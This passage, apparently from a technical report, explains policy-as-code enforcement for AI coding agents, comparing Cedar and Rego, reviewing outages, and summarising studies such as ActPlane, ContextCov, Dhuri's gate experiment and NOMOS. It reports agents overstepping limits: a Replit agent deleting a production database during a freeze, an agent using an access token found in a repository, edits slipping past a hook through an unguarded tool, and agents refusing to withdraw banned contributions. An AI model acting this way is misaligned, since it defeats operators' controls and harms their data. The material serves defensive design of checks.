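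Much of the remaining gap comes from where each group looked for evidence. Zheng and colleagues asked whether a system watching the agent could observe what the policy is about, while Voria and colleagues required a trace in what the agent committed. "Run the linter" is explicit and concrete, and a system watching the agent would see the command, but the committed files can look the same whether the agent ran the linter or just wrote tidy code. Instructions about building and running the software made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete instructions but only 2.9% of the observable ones.

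Dang and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in the same runs. Of their 823 checks, 684 read only the final files or the commit message, 66 compare the code before and after the change, and 73 need a record of what the agent did. Two identical patches can therefore differ in compliance. Few of the rules cover process, perhaps because the documentation is written for outside contributors, whom open-source maintainers can't watch at work. Yet in the runs where the agent solved its task, 50.3% of the violations appeared only in the record of its actions. Rules about disclosing the use of AI probably account for many of these, because they applied to nearly every run and agents seldom followed them.

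A team can sometimes do without such a record by checking the result instead of the process. It can run the linter itself on the committed files, as Dang and colleagues do for rules that name a suitable tool, counting only the problems that the change introduced. Continuous integration can also rerun the test suite. Neither check shows whether the agent ran anything before committing, but most teams would not care as long as the code passes. The dependency rule still needs a separate record, because the committed files show that a library has a new version but not whether anybody agreed to it.

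## How a rule is written, evaluated and tested as code

Once a team knows what a check must inspect and where it will get its facts, it can write the rule. Many organizations use *policy as code*, which means keeping rules in versioned, tested source files. A program called a *policy engine* compares a proposed action with the rules and returns a decision.

The usual alternative is to build each rule into the software it governs. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a to-do-list application in which four nested conditions decide who can open a list. A programmer could easily leave a "not" out of one of them. An auditor would have to read the program to find out who has access, and adding a new role would mean editing code in several places. If the rules are in separate files, the application needs only one call to the engine, and that call stays the same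 when the rules change.

### From request to decision

Suppose an agent asks to release a new version of a company's checkout service. The decision takes four steps:

1. The release tool assembles a request that states who is asking, what action they want, what it would affect, and the circumstances, such as the time.
2. The tool sends the request to the policy engine, which may also hold facts such as who belongs to which team.
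3. The engine evaluates the rules and returns a decision, often with a reason.
4. The release tool carries out the decision by releasing the version or returning an error to the agent.

The engine can't stop a release on its own. Cedar's documentation tells developers to call the engine before each operation in their code, so an operation without that call runs unchecked. If the agent can also release by copying files straight to the server, a rule in the release tool won't prevent that.

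*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical data access policy that checks the user's login and role, the device, the time and a risk score, but has no field for what the user wants to do. Such a policy treats an agent's request to read a table the same way as a request to delete it.

With agents, the missing field can come from the tool call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* says that rules in one AWS service for running agents can refer to a tool call's parameters. A team could therefore let an agent use the release tool only for the test environment.

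### How Cedar decides

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules that AWS uses in its own products. Each rule starts with its effect, permit or forbid. Its scope can then limit who is asking, the action and the resource, and optional conditions can narrow it further. A company might write these two rules for releases:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"payments",
  action == Action::"release",
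  resource == Service::"checkout"
);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"release", resource)
when { context.frozen };
```

The first rule lets any member of the payments team, person or agent, release the checkout service. The second forbids every release during a freeze, a period when the company wants no changes.

A rule matches a request if its scope and conditions are all true. Cedar allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule matches, and denies it in every other case. So it denies a request that matches no rule, and one matching forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. A payments engineer's request to release the checkout service during a freeze matches both rules above, so Cedar denies it. The order of the rules makes no difference. Cutler and colleagues proved these properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found several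 bugs in Cedar in the process.

Cedar's error handling is less cautious. If a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule, which its security guide calls "skip-on-error". Suppose the release tool leaves `frozen` out of a request. The forbid rule causes an error when it tries to read the missing field, so Cedar ignores it. The permit rule still matches, and the release goes ahead during the freeze. An error in a permit rule is less dangerous, because ignoring that rule can only lead to an unnecessary refusal.

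Cedar has two defences against this. Before anyone uses the rules, a validator can compare them with a schema, a list of the fields that each kind of request contains. If the schema marks `frozen` as optional, the validator rejects a rule that reads it without first checking that it is there. If the schema marks it as required, the validator accepts the rule, and the protection depends on the release tool sending the field. With its decision, Cedar also returns a list of the rules that failed, so the release tool can refuse whenever that list isn't empty.

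### How Rego differs

Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose policy engine whose rules are written in Rego. It receives a request as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and can return any JSON value. *Open Policy Agent Deep Dive* (Hinrichs and Sandall) gives true, a person's name and a list of servers as possible results. This flexibility makes Rego suitable for inspecting files as well as deciding who may do what. An example in *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) uses Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure. A Rego rule reads the list of changes Terraform is about to make and returns a message for every server without a required tag.

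Rego has no built-in permit and forbid, so the author names the rules, often `allow` or `deny`, and decides how to combine them. A rule lists conditions, and if they all hold, its value is true unless the author has specified another. If any condition fails, the rule is *undefined*, meaning it has no value. To refuse requests by default, as Cedar does, the author has to add a line that makes `allow` false when no rule applies.

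A missing field also makes a condition undefined. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. A rule is meant to reject any new program unless it has labels for its name, environment and owner. If a program has no labels at all, the labels field is missing, so the rule becomes undefined and doesn't reject the program, even though this is the most serious violation. The repaired rule treats a missing field as an empty list of labels.

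| Situation | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matches | Deny | Undefined, unless the author sets a default |
| One rule permits and another forbids | Deny | Depends on how the author combines them |
| A rule reads a missing field | The rule fails and Cedar ignores it | The rule is usually undefined |
| Possible results | Allow or deny | Any JSON value |

Cutler and colleagues, who mostly work at AWS, measured Cedar as 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications. Speed hardly matters for a company that makes a few releases a day. More usefully, Cedar's narrower design lets a program compare two sets of rules across every possible request.

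In one example, a to-do application has a rule that lets all users create lists and see the lists they own, and a second rule that forbids interns from creating lists. A developer simplifies the rules by merging the ban into the first one. The analysis finds a request that the old and new versions handle differently, because interns can no longer see their own lists. Hand-written tests would catch this only if someone had thought to test an intern viewing their own list. Encoding and solving such a question took about 75 milliseconds on average.

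### The Friday norm in ten lines

The norm against late Friday releases needs more precise terms before a program can check it. In this example, "late" means 3 p.m. or later in Los Angeles, where the engineers work. A release is anything the release tool sends to production, including a change to settings alone. A fix is urgent if a manager on the duty list has declared it urgent. The release tool fills in that manager's name from its login records, because an agent that could enter the name itself could make any release urgent.

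In Rego, the rule fits in ten lines:

```
package release

now := [time.now_ns(), "America/Los_Angeles"]

default allow := false
allow if input.environment in {"test", "staging"}
allow if input.urgent_by in data.duty_managers
allow if time.weekday(now) != "Friday"
allow if {
    [hour, _, _] := time.clock(now)
    hour < 15
}
```

Each `allow if` is a separate way to get permission, and one is enough. The environment line names the two environments that the norm doesn't cover. Exempting everything except "production" would also have exempted a release tool that used the name "prod".

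Suppose the first draft had set `now` to `time.now_ns()` alone, without the time zone. The team writes four tests, all for releases to production:

| Time in Los Angeles | Who declared it urgent | Expected result | First draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 16:00 | Nobody | Allow | Allow |
| Friday, 16:00 | Nobody | Refuse | Refuse |
| Friday, 16:00 | A duty manager | Allow | Allow |
| Friday, 17:30 | Nobody | Refuse | **Allow** |

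The fourth test fails because the functions documented in Open Policy Agent's *Time* use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) unless the author names a zone. In summer, 5:30 p.m. on Friday in Los Angeles is 12:30 a.m. on Saturday in UTC. The first draft would have refused ordinary releases on Fridays from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Los Angeles time, then allowed them. The second test passes only by luck, because 4 p.m. in Los Angeles is 11 p.m. in UTC, which is also late on Friday. Sentinel, a policy language from HashiCorp, uses UTC too.

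A Rego test is itself a rule, with a name that starts with `test_`. It can supply an invented request and replace the clock with a fixed time, so nobody has to wait for Friday to run it:

```
package release_test

import data.release

test_friday_evening_refused if {
    # Friday 5 June 2026, 17:30 in Los Angeles
    not release.allow with input as {"environment": "production"}
        with time.now_ns as 1780705800000000000
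}
```

With the time zone in place, all four tests pass. But the rule still allows a release at 12:01 a.m. on Saturday, because the written norm mentions only Friday. The people who could repair a broken release are away on Saturday too. Neither the rule nor the tests can reveal this gap if the same person wrote both from that norm.

### What tests find

The first draft of a rule often misses violations. In *How to Govern AI-Generated Infrastructure with Policy as Code and OPA*, Adeniyi (2026) builds a Rego check for cloud infrastructure and tries it on a real repository with known security problems. The obvious version of the check misses five of the nine violations. Adeniyi recommends writing the tests before the policy, and later has a language model write a policy that must also pass those tests.

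Zhang and colleagues collected 1,159 real faults in Rego rules, each with the developer's repair, from 2,847 active GitHub repositories. The largest group was 348 syntax errors, which the standard tools report before the rule runs. But 196 faults (17%) passed these tools' checks and failed only when the tests ran. In 698 cases, fixing the first error exposed an error of another kind.

The true share of faults that only a test can reveal is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues kept a fault only if the standard tools or the project's tests detected it, so their collection leaves out wrong rules that the tools missed and the tests didn't cover. The Friday rule would have been left out if it had lacked its fourth test.

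A successful test run can also be misleading. The test command described in Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* reports success even if it runs no tests, for instance because somebody misspelled a test's name. An extra setting makes the command fail instead, and a team that runs it automatically should probably turn that setting on. The command can also list the lines of a rule that no test has reached. If none of the Friday tests had involved a duty manager, for example, the list would normally include the line about urgent fixes.

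### From reporting to blocking

Even a well-tested rule can cause a *false block*, a refusal of an action that the norm permits. DevOps teams, which both build and run their software, therefore often introduce a rule in stages. At first, the engine logs the real requests it would have refused but lets them through, and the team uses the log to correct the rule. Next, the engine warns the person or agent making such a request, still without stopping them. It starts to block requests only when the warnings are nearly always right.

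Gatekeeper, which applies Open Policy Agent's rules to Kubernetes, lets a team choose whether a rule silently records a violation, returns a warning or rejects the change when someone submits it. Its audit function also regularly checks what is already running and lists the violations, so a team can see how much of its existing setup breaks a new rule before the rule blocks anything.

Sentinel has three enforcement levels. If an *advisory* rule fails, the person sees the failure and the work continues. A *soft mandatory* rule stops the work unless someone with the right permission overrides it. Nobody can override a *hard mandatory* rule, so the work can't continue until it satisfies the rule or someone changes or removes the rule. Under Sentinel, the team could leave the exception for urgent fixes out of the Friday rule, make the rule soft mandatory and give duty managers permission to override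 it. The rule would be shorter, but the definition of an urgent fix would again be unwritten and left to the managers.

The reporting stage works best for rules about common events. A rule against late Friday releases may log nothing for a month, because there are only four or five Fridays and engineers who follow the norm won't attempt a late release on any of them. The empty log is little evidence that the rule works, especially if the first late release comes from an agent that wasn't given the norm. For rare events, the team has to rely more on invented test cases.

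The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Open Policy Agent, has published practitioners' advice in its Automated Governance Maturity Model, which it summarizes in four parts. Teams should version and test their *policies*, so that people and programs work from the same text. *Evaluation* should be continuous and cover both repositories and running systems. *Enforcement* should automatically block or repair whatever breaks a policy, and *audit* evidence should accumulate throughout the other three. The separation between evaluation and enforcement fits the staged approach well, since a team in the reporting stage already evaluates its policies but doesn't yet enforce them.

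CNCF also suggests measuring which policies catch the most problems, and reporting violations to AI coding assistants so they can improve later code. It thinks policy engines work well for clear yes-or-no rules, but that AI-generated changes often fall into a grey area, and it recommends that language models and people review those. These recommendations seem sensible, but they come from practitioners' experience, and CNCF gives no measurements of how well they work.

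### Who uses policy as code

Foalem and colleagues did the first large study of policy as code in open-source projects. They searched the web in March 2025, found 28 tools and kept nine that were open-source and mainly intended for policy. They then searched GitHub for files written for these tools and found 5,942 repositories, of which 399 passed their filters for popularity and activity in 2024. The researchers labelled each repository by purpose. A language model proposed categories for a sample of 373 policy files, and two researchers checked the categories.

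| Tool | Share of repositories | Share of policy files |
|---|---|---|
| Open Policy Agent | 29% | 62% |
| Kyverno | 21% | 16% |
| Pulumi | 20% | 4% |
| Cloud Custodian | 16% | 3% |
| Gatekeeper | 16% | 7% |
| Sentinel | 5% | 4% |
| Cedar | 4% | 1% |

About 85% of the repositories used only one of the nine tools. Security accounted for 65.4% of the policies and compliance with standards for 21.3%. Rules about deploying software, the closest category to the Friday norm, shared the remaining 13% with cost control and workflow automation. The tools can enforce a team's working habits, but these projects mostly used them for security and compliance.

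The study is better evidence of which tools people publish examples for than of how companies govern their own work. Tutorials, demonstrations and other documentation made up 37% of the repositories, and reusable tools and libraries made up 32%. Only 17% were for running infrastructure and 12% were applications. Companies usually keep their own release rules in private repositories, which the study couldn't include. The figures also predate most of the recent interest in using these engines to control agents.

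### When the checker fails

A policy engine and everything that supplies it with rules and facts are software, so they can have bugs. Two large outages began with faults in programs meant to check other people's requests.

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook's engineers ran a command to assess the capacity of the network that connects the company's data centers. The command disconnected all of them. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands to prevent this kind of mistake, but a bug kept it from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021). Facebook declined to tell Communications of the ACM more about the tool, so the nature of the bug isn't public.

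A second automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which other computers use to find its websites, stop announcing their location if they can't reach a data center. This makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, because traffic can go to another. With the whole network down, all the name servers stopped announcing their locations at once, and nobody could find Facebook even though the servers were still running. The rule worked as written, but its designers had apparently not allowed for every facility losing its connection at the same time.

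The failure also broke many of the tools that engineers would normally use to fix it. Facebook had to send people to the data centers, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook still thought the security was worth the slower recovery, because it expects such events to be rare. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the outage at about six hours.

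The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorized and within the customer's quota. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to code for additional quota checks that Google had added two weeks earlier. Google had rolled out the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only if a policy used the new feature, and no policy did during the rollout.

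At about 10:45 a.m. California time, somebody added a policy record with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code used a missing value and had no error handling, so Service Control kept crashing and restarting in every region. Requests to many Google products failed. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded the database they depended on.

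Google had released the code in stages, but not the data. It decided to release such data gradually in future, leaving time to detect problems, and to put new features in critical programs behind switches that are off by default. The Friday rule also depends on data, namely the list of duty managers. If somebody accidentally publishes an empty list, no manager can declare a fix urgent, even though the rule has not changed and all four tests still pass. A team should therefore check changes to the data before the engine uses them, for example by rejecting an empty list.

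Facebook's checker let a harmful command through, while Google's stopped harmless requests. Google's remedy is to make Service Control *fail open*, so that a request can proceed if a check breaks. This is reasonable for a quota, since a customer who briefly exceeds a limit does little harm. But the check on a command that can disconnect every data center should *fail closed*, meaning that the system refuses the command when it can't check it.

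The Friday rule is a harder case. If the policy engine goes down at four on a Friday and the release tool fails closed, it also blocks urgent fixes, perhaps including the one that would repair the engine. If it fails open, an agent can release anything just before the weekend. Failing closed is probably the better default, as long as a duty manager can release a fix through a logged process that doesn't depend on the engine.

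## Advice in a prompt compared with a check that blocks

A team that has written and tested its Friday rule still has to choose how to apply it. It can *guide* the agent by putting the rule in the instruction file, *detect* breaches by running a program on Monday morning that lists the late releases, or *prevent* breaches by making the release tool block them. Guidance takes the least effort and prevention is the most reliable, but prevention also blocks releases that somebody should have allowed.

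### Chains, penalties and training

Computer scientists and legal theorists worked on this choice long before AI agents wrote software. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) used the library regulations of Imperial College to argue that a formal description of a system governed by norms must separate what ought to happen from what does happen. Borrowers ought to return books on time, for example, but the library also needs rules for late books.

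Later research on systems of many independent programs distinguishes two ways to enforce a norm. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) explains that *regimentation* makes breaches impossible but reduces the programs' autonomy, while *sanctioning* only discourages breaches by penalizing them. Sanctioning works only if breaches are detected. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) says it remains common because regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible.

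Bench-Capon's *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* adds a third way to get norms followed, with an example from Ullmann-Margalit's work on social norms. Two machine-gunners must delay the enemy, and each is tempted to run. The army can chain them to their guns, shoot deserters, or train them to feel enough loyalty to stay.

A release tool that refuses late releases works like the chain. An instruction file is more like the training, but much weaker. A penalty in one session does little to deter an agent that starts the next without the previous conversation. Detecting a violation is still useful because the team can undo the work or return the error to the agent to correct.

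Making a norm impossible to break also prevents violations that are justified. In another of Bench-Capon's examples, a norm keeps an eastbound train out of a narrow tunnel until the westbound train has left it. If the westbound train gets stuck inside, the eastbound train may have to enter slowly to rescue the passengers, and a system that made this impossible would prevent the rescue. *Governing Governance* (2017) makes the same point about a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency.

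### A freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a production database during a code freeze. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, which still had the access it needed to delete the data.

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) attributes a deletion of this kind to "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which the operator only asks the model to respect a policy. She would instead have a policy engine apply an access rule at a point the agent can't bypass. During a freeze, for instance, the database could accept only read requests from the agent, so the data would survive an attempted deletion.

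Detection would not have been enough here, because an alert after the deletion doesn't bring the data back. It is usually enough for the service-layout norm, because an automatic test can find a missing folder in a pull request after the agent has broken the norm but before anyone else has received the code.

### Where a rule can sit

| Place | What a rule there can act on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
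| Instruction file | Anything the model can interpret, including tone and purpose | It can't stop an agent that ignores it |
| Hook | The name and arguments of a tool call, before it runs | Tools the hook doesn't cover, and some indirect effects of permitted calls |
| Continuous integration | The proposed files, and the results of tests that it runs itself | Actions that leave no trace in the files, and damage already done |
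| Operating system | Programs starting, files changing and network connections opening | The meaning of text, and changes inside a remote service |
| Target service | Every request that reaches the service | The reason for the request, and anything that happens elsewhere |

Hooks are easy to get slightly wrong. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026), the developer Markus Eisele describes adding a hook to keep an agent's edits inside two source folders. The agent made the requested changes and the test passed, but neither edit had gone through the hook. Eisele had attached it to the tool for writing files, and the agent had used a different tool that applies patches. No harm resulted, but he found the gap only by reading the list of tool calls. Once the hook covered four editing tools, it blocked a permitted edit because the tool's arguments weren't in the documented format.

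Even a hook that covers every tool can miss indirect actions, because it inspects the request and not everything that follows from it. Checks in the operating system or the target service are closer to the effect, so actions are less likely to get past them, but these checks usually have less information about why an action was taken. For example, a database can block a column rename, but it has no way to check on its own whether the database team agreed to it.

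### Whether checks improve compliance

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested executable checks on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. A language model wrote an AGENTS.md file for each project from the project's documentation and settings. The agent had this file in every condition, and in one condition it had nothing more. In another, a second model reviewed each patch against the file and sent back comments. In the ContextCov condition, programs generated from the file inspected the agent's commands and code and returned a specific error for each violation. The agent had up to five rounds to respond to the comments or errors.

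With ContextCov, 88.3% of the final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% with the file alone and 50.3% with the reviewing model. All the remaining violations under ContextCov were in the source code, and none concerned commands or architecture. ContextCov took an average of 28 seconds per task to produce its feedback, compared with 134 seconds for the reviewing model.

These compliance figures favour ContextCov, because its agent had several chances to satisfy the same ContextCov checks later used to score its work. Likewise, when the reviewing model did the grading, the patches it had reviewed did best, with 50.3% drawing no complaints compared with about 30% in each of the other conditions. ContextCov's checks were also imperfect. Human annotators agreed with 82.8% of a sample of the violations it reported in the projects' existing code.

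The bug-fix rate is a fairer measure because SWE-bench has its own tests for it. The agent fixed 57.3% of the bugs with ContextCov, 53.0% with the file alone and 52.3% with the reviewing model. The improvement is small, but there is no sign that strict checks hindered the agent.

Zheng and colleagues put the checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open files, start other programs or use the network. Their system, ActPlane, can apply the rule "no commit until tests pass" by keeping track of three kinds of event:

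1. When the agent changes a source file, any earlier test run stops counting.
2. When the test command finishes successfully, ActPlane records it. A run that fails or crashes doesn't count.
3. When a program tries to commit, ActPlane looks for a successful run since the last change. If there is none, it stops the commit and returns a message saying which tests to run.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane with 38 rules from real instruction files. They had a model produce 190 coding sessions, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 complied. They then replayed each session under different enforcement systems and let an agent continue for up to five more steps. A language model judged whether the agent had returned to compliance.

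With ActPlane, the agent corrected 86 of the 114 violations. It corrected 38 to 44 with three systems that inspect tool calls, and 27 with a version of ActPlane that blocked the same actions but gave no explanation. The paper's claim that ActPlane resolves 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations comes from these figures, so the 3.2 compares ActPlane with the version that gave no explanation.

ActPlane detected almost the same share of violations with explanations (77%) as without them (75%). But the agent complied in 98% of the detected cases after an explanation, and in only 31% after a bare refusal. A block therefore works much better when it comes with advice. However, ActPlane wrongly disrupted 18 of the 76 compliant sessions with explanations, compared with only 1 without them. Rules that a model had written too broadly caused 17 of those 18 disruptions.

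ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a heavier job, compiling the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%. Its advantage is probably smaller in ordinary work than on the benchmark, because two thirds of the benchmark's violations were indirect by design, and the systems performed about equally well on direct ones. On 21 coding tasks that were more typical, ActPlane raised the compliance score by only 2.8 points compared with no enforcement.

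Zheng and colleagues also ran 361 workplace tasks designed to lead an agent into harmful actions. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these. Its kernel rules did not cover the other 28, which involved harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, or changes inside a remote service. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

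### Rules that tell an agent to stop

Some rules seem much harder for an agent to follow than others. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 issues from 49 open-source projects that have written rules about AI contributions. The agents had to fix each issue and prepare a pull request. If an agent broke the project's rule, it received one message naming the rule and asking it to correct the submission.

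| What the rule requires | Compliance without help | Compliance after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Run certain checks | 4% to 92%, depending on the agent | 90% to 100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 55% to 97% |
| Don't contribute AI-written work | 0% | 0% to 23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | 0% to 33% |

When the harness didn't load the relevant rule, agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 cases (3.5%). High compliance without help, such as GPT-5.5's 92% on running checks, therefore came mostly from the agent's usual behavior.

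Putting the exact rule into an instruction file raised disclosure to between 60% and 77% for three of the agents, but it hardly changed how often they ran the checks. It also rarely led agents to obey bans on AI contributions. Three agents never declined to contribute, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs. Even when a message told GPT-5.5 about the ban and asked it to withdraw, it kept its work in all 30 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew most often, in 7 of 30 runs.

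Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that add a step to their work but resist instructions to undo that work. The results fit this explanation, but the agents may also have resisted because the user had asked for a fix that an outside project had forbidden, and they could not satisfy both. A company's own agent would face less of a conflict, because the same organization sets the task and the rule. The results for leaving a step to a human are also rough, with only nine or ten runs per agent, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study.

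Still, the Friday norm and the duty to ask the database team both require an agent to stop before finishing its task. Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules outside the agent, for example with a check that blocks the merge or a required human review. For disclosure, the harness could fill in the model's name, because GPT-5.3-Codex often named another company's model as the author.

Newer agents stopped more readily when a service refused them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran four coding agents in October 2026 on small repositories with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Three of the agents also faced situations that tempted them to cross a boundary. In one, the approved route to a service refused the request, while the documentation described an older route marked "do not use". The agents stopped and reported the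 refusal in 44 of 45 runs, including every run with no rules file.

Dhuri also put a gate in front of the service to block a fixed list of forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. One agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, made all the attempts, and the gate blocked every one. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs with the neutral file, though the service itself refused 3 of them.

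The experiment can't show whether the rules file would have replaced the gate. Dhuri had planned to test runs with and without the file, both with the gate on and with it off, but a script error left the gate on throughout. One result hints that the file had some effect. In all five relevant runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. When the file was present, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt. Five runs are too few to tell. The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, since Dhuri, unlike many teams, knew every forbidden request in advance.

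### The case for advice, and the reply

Advice costs little. In Dhuri's test, the rules file added about 3 cents to a series of Claude Code tasks that cost 78 cents without it. Advice can also cover norms that no program can check. Baracaldo gives the example of a chatbot that should not flatter its users. Researchers are still working out what counts as flattery, and there is no exact mechanism for checking it.

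Advice also avoids many false blocks, which were not rare in the tests of ActPlane. An agent told to avoid late Friday releases can still release a fix for a broken checkout page, but a program that blocks those releases will also block the fix unless someone has written that exception. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly by design, which leads to more false blocks. Given an instruction to use pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, it blocks three rival tools everywhere, even if the developer meant the instruction for only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false block by clarifying the rule, whereas unnoticed violations accumulate. This is reasonable when a developer is available, but a false block may leave an agent stuck if it is working overnight.

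However, advice can also make an agent's results worse. Dhuri's rules file told agents to require a unique key for any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment, so that a repeated request wouldn't take effect twice. It also told them to do exactly what the task asked and nothing more. Codex CLI added the key requirement to operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned it. Its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The tests followed Dhuri's reading of the two rules, and Codex CLI's reading was defensible, but a team that gives the same file to several agents can't assume they will all interpret it the same way.

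A more serious objection is that advice can fail without warning. Baracaldo points out that a team can write any policy as a request to a model, which gives the impression that something enforces it. Voria and colleagues' study of real commits suggests that compliance is uneven. If an agent has a 1% chance of ignoring a rule at each of 200 independent opportunities a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 87%. A single breach hardly matters if it puts a folder in the wrong place, but it could do serious harm if it deletes a production database.

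The choice therefore depends on how much harm a single breach would do, how much disruption a false block would cause, and how exactly the team can state the rule. The layout norm needs only a line in the instruction file and a test on the pull request. A ban on deleting production data is exact and a breach may be irreversible, so it belongs in the database's permissions. The Friday rule should probably be in both the instruction file, so that the agent can plan to finish by Thursday, and the release tool, with a refusal message that names the duty manager who can declare a fix urgent.

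## Translating written policy into rules with language models

A team with a handful of norms can write its rules by hand. An organization with a policy of several pages may prefer to have a language model do it, and several research groups built systems for this in 2025 and 2026. Most follow roughly the same steps:

1. A program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause.
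3. Programs, other models or people check the proposed rules and repair or reject the faulty ones.
4. The surviving rules go into a *gate*, an ordinary program that allows or blocks each tool call.

The model translates the policy before the agent starts, so the gate is fast and treats identical requests identically. But the gate applies the rules without judgement, so if the model mistranslated a clause, the gate will enforce the mistake every time. Much therefore depends on the third step, where the systems differ most.

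Many of the tests use τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. An agent works for an airline, a retailer or a telecom company under a written policy, and another language model plays the customer. A program then scores the agent on whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

### What a NOMOS rule contains

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted what goes wrong when a model translates a policy. A rule in their system has five parts. This one comes from the airline policy:

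| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 |
| Type | Forbidden |
| Guarded tools | `update_reservation_flights` |
| Condition | `cabin_is_basic_economy` |
| Source sentence | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." |

A *forbidden* rule blocks the guarded tools while its condition is true, and a *precondition* rule blocks them until its condition is true. If a fact is missing, a precondition keeps blocking the call, while a forbidden rule lets it through. Preconditions are therefore the preferred rule type in NOMOS for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

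The model chooses conditions from a closed vocabulary, which for τ²-bench has 34 conditions, each with a small program that evaluates it. People prepare this vocabulary once for each domain, and record which tools can satisfy or clear each condition and which arguments it reads. The model only completes the phrase "block when", and a program determines the rule's type. In an earlier version the model wrote more freely, and some rules were reversed, blocking what the policy permitted. Yu, Kim and Choi report that the closed vocabulary eliminated this error, although a telecom rule described below has much the same fault.

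A model may also translate the same clause differently from one attempt to the next. NOMOS therefore runs each clause through the model five times and keeps only what appears in a majority of the translations. For the airline policy, this took 40 calls to a fairly small model on the company's own hardware, so the policy never left the premises.

While the agent works, the gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages. If the agent claims that the customer has approved a payment, perhaps because a malicious document told it so, the gate ignores the claim. Each confirmation covers only one attempt. In one conversation, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent silently tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. Yu, Kim and Choi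 defend this behavior because an agent retrying alone could depart from what the customer approved. That is a sensible precaution for a payment, but this customer had already agreed to the same booking.

### The rule that blocked authentication

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation by finding their user id, either from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. If the gate had enforced it, a conversation would have gone like this:

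1. The customer gives an email address.
2. The agent calls `find_user_id_by_email` to look the customer up.
3. The gate finds that nobody has authenticated the customer, and blocks the call.
4. The agent tries `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, the only other tool that can authenticate anyone, and the gate blocks that too.

The rule blocked the two lookup tools that could clear its own condition, so no retail conversation could have got past it. NOMOS catches this fault by comparing the tools that the rule guards with the tools that can clear its condition. It then removes the lookup tools from the guarded set and keeps the rest of the rule, without having to interpret the policy again. A model could make the same mistake with an engineering norm, for example by translating "run the tests before anything else" into a rule that also blocks the test command.

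The other checks are about as simple:

| Fault in a proposed rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tools that would clear its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| It demands the customer's confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| Its condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever clear its condition | 5 | 0 |
| It covers every tool, and NOMOS can't narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
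| **All faults** | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

NOMOS reduced 79 candidate airline rules to 10 and 53 candidate retail rules to 5. These figures understate the model's performance, because NOMOS asks it for everything five times and merged 42 of the airline candidates and 45 of the retail ones as duplicates.

The remaining faults are serious, though. In a separate run, Yu, Kim and Choi froze a set of candidate rules and turned off the checks. In that run, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A stronger model did not solve the problem. One of its airline rules required authentication in a domain with no authentication tool, so it would have blocked every call.

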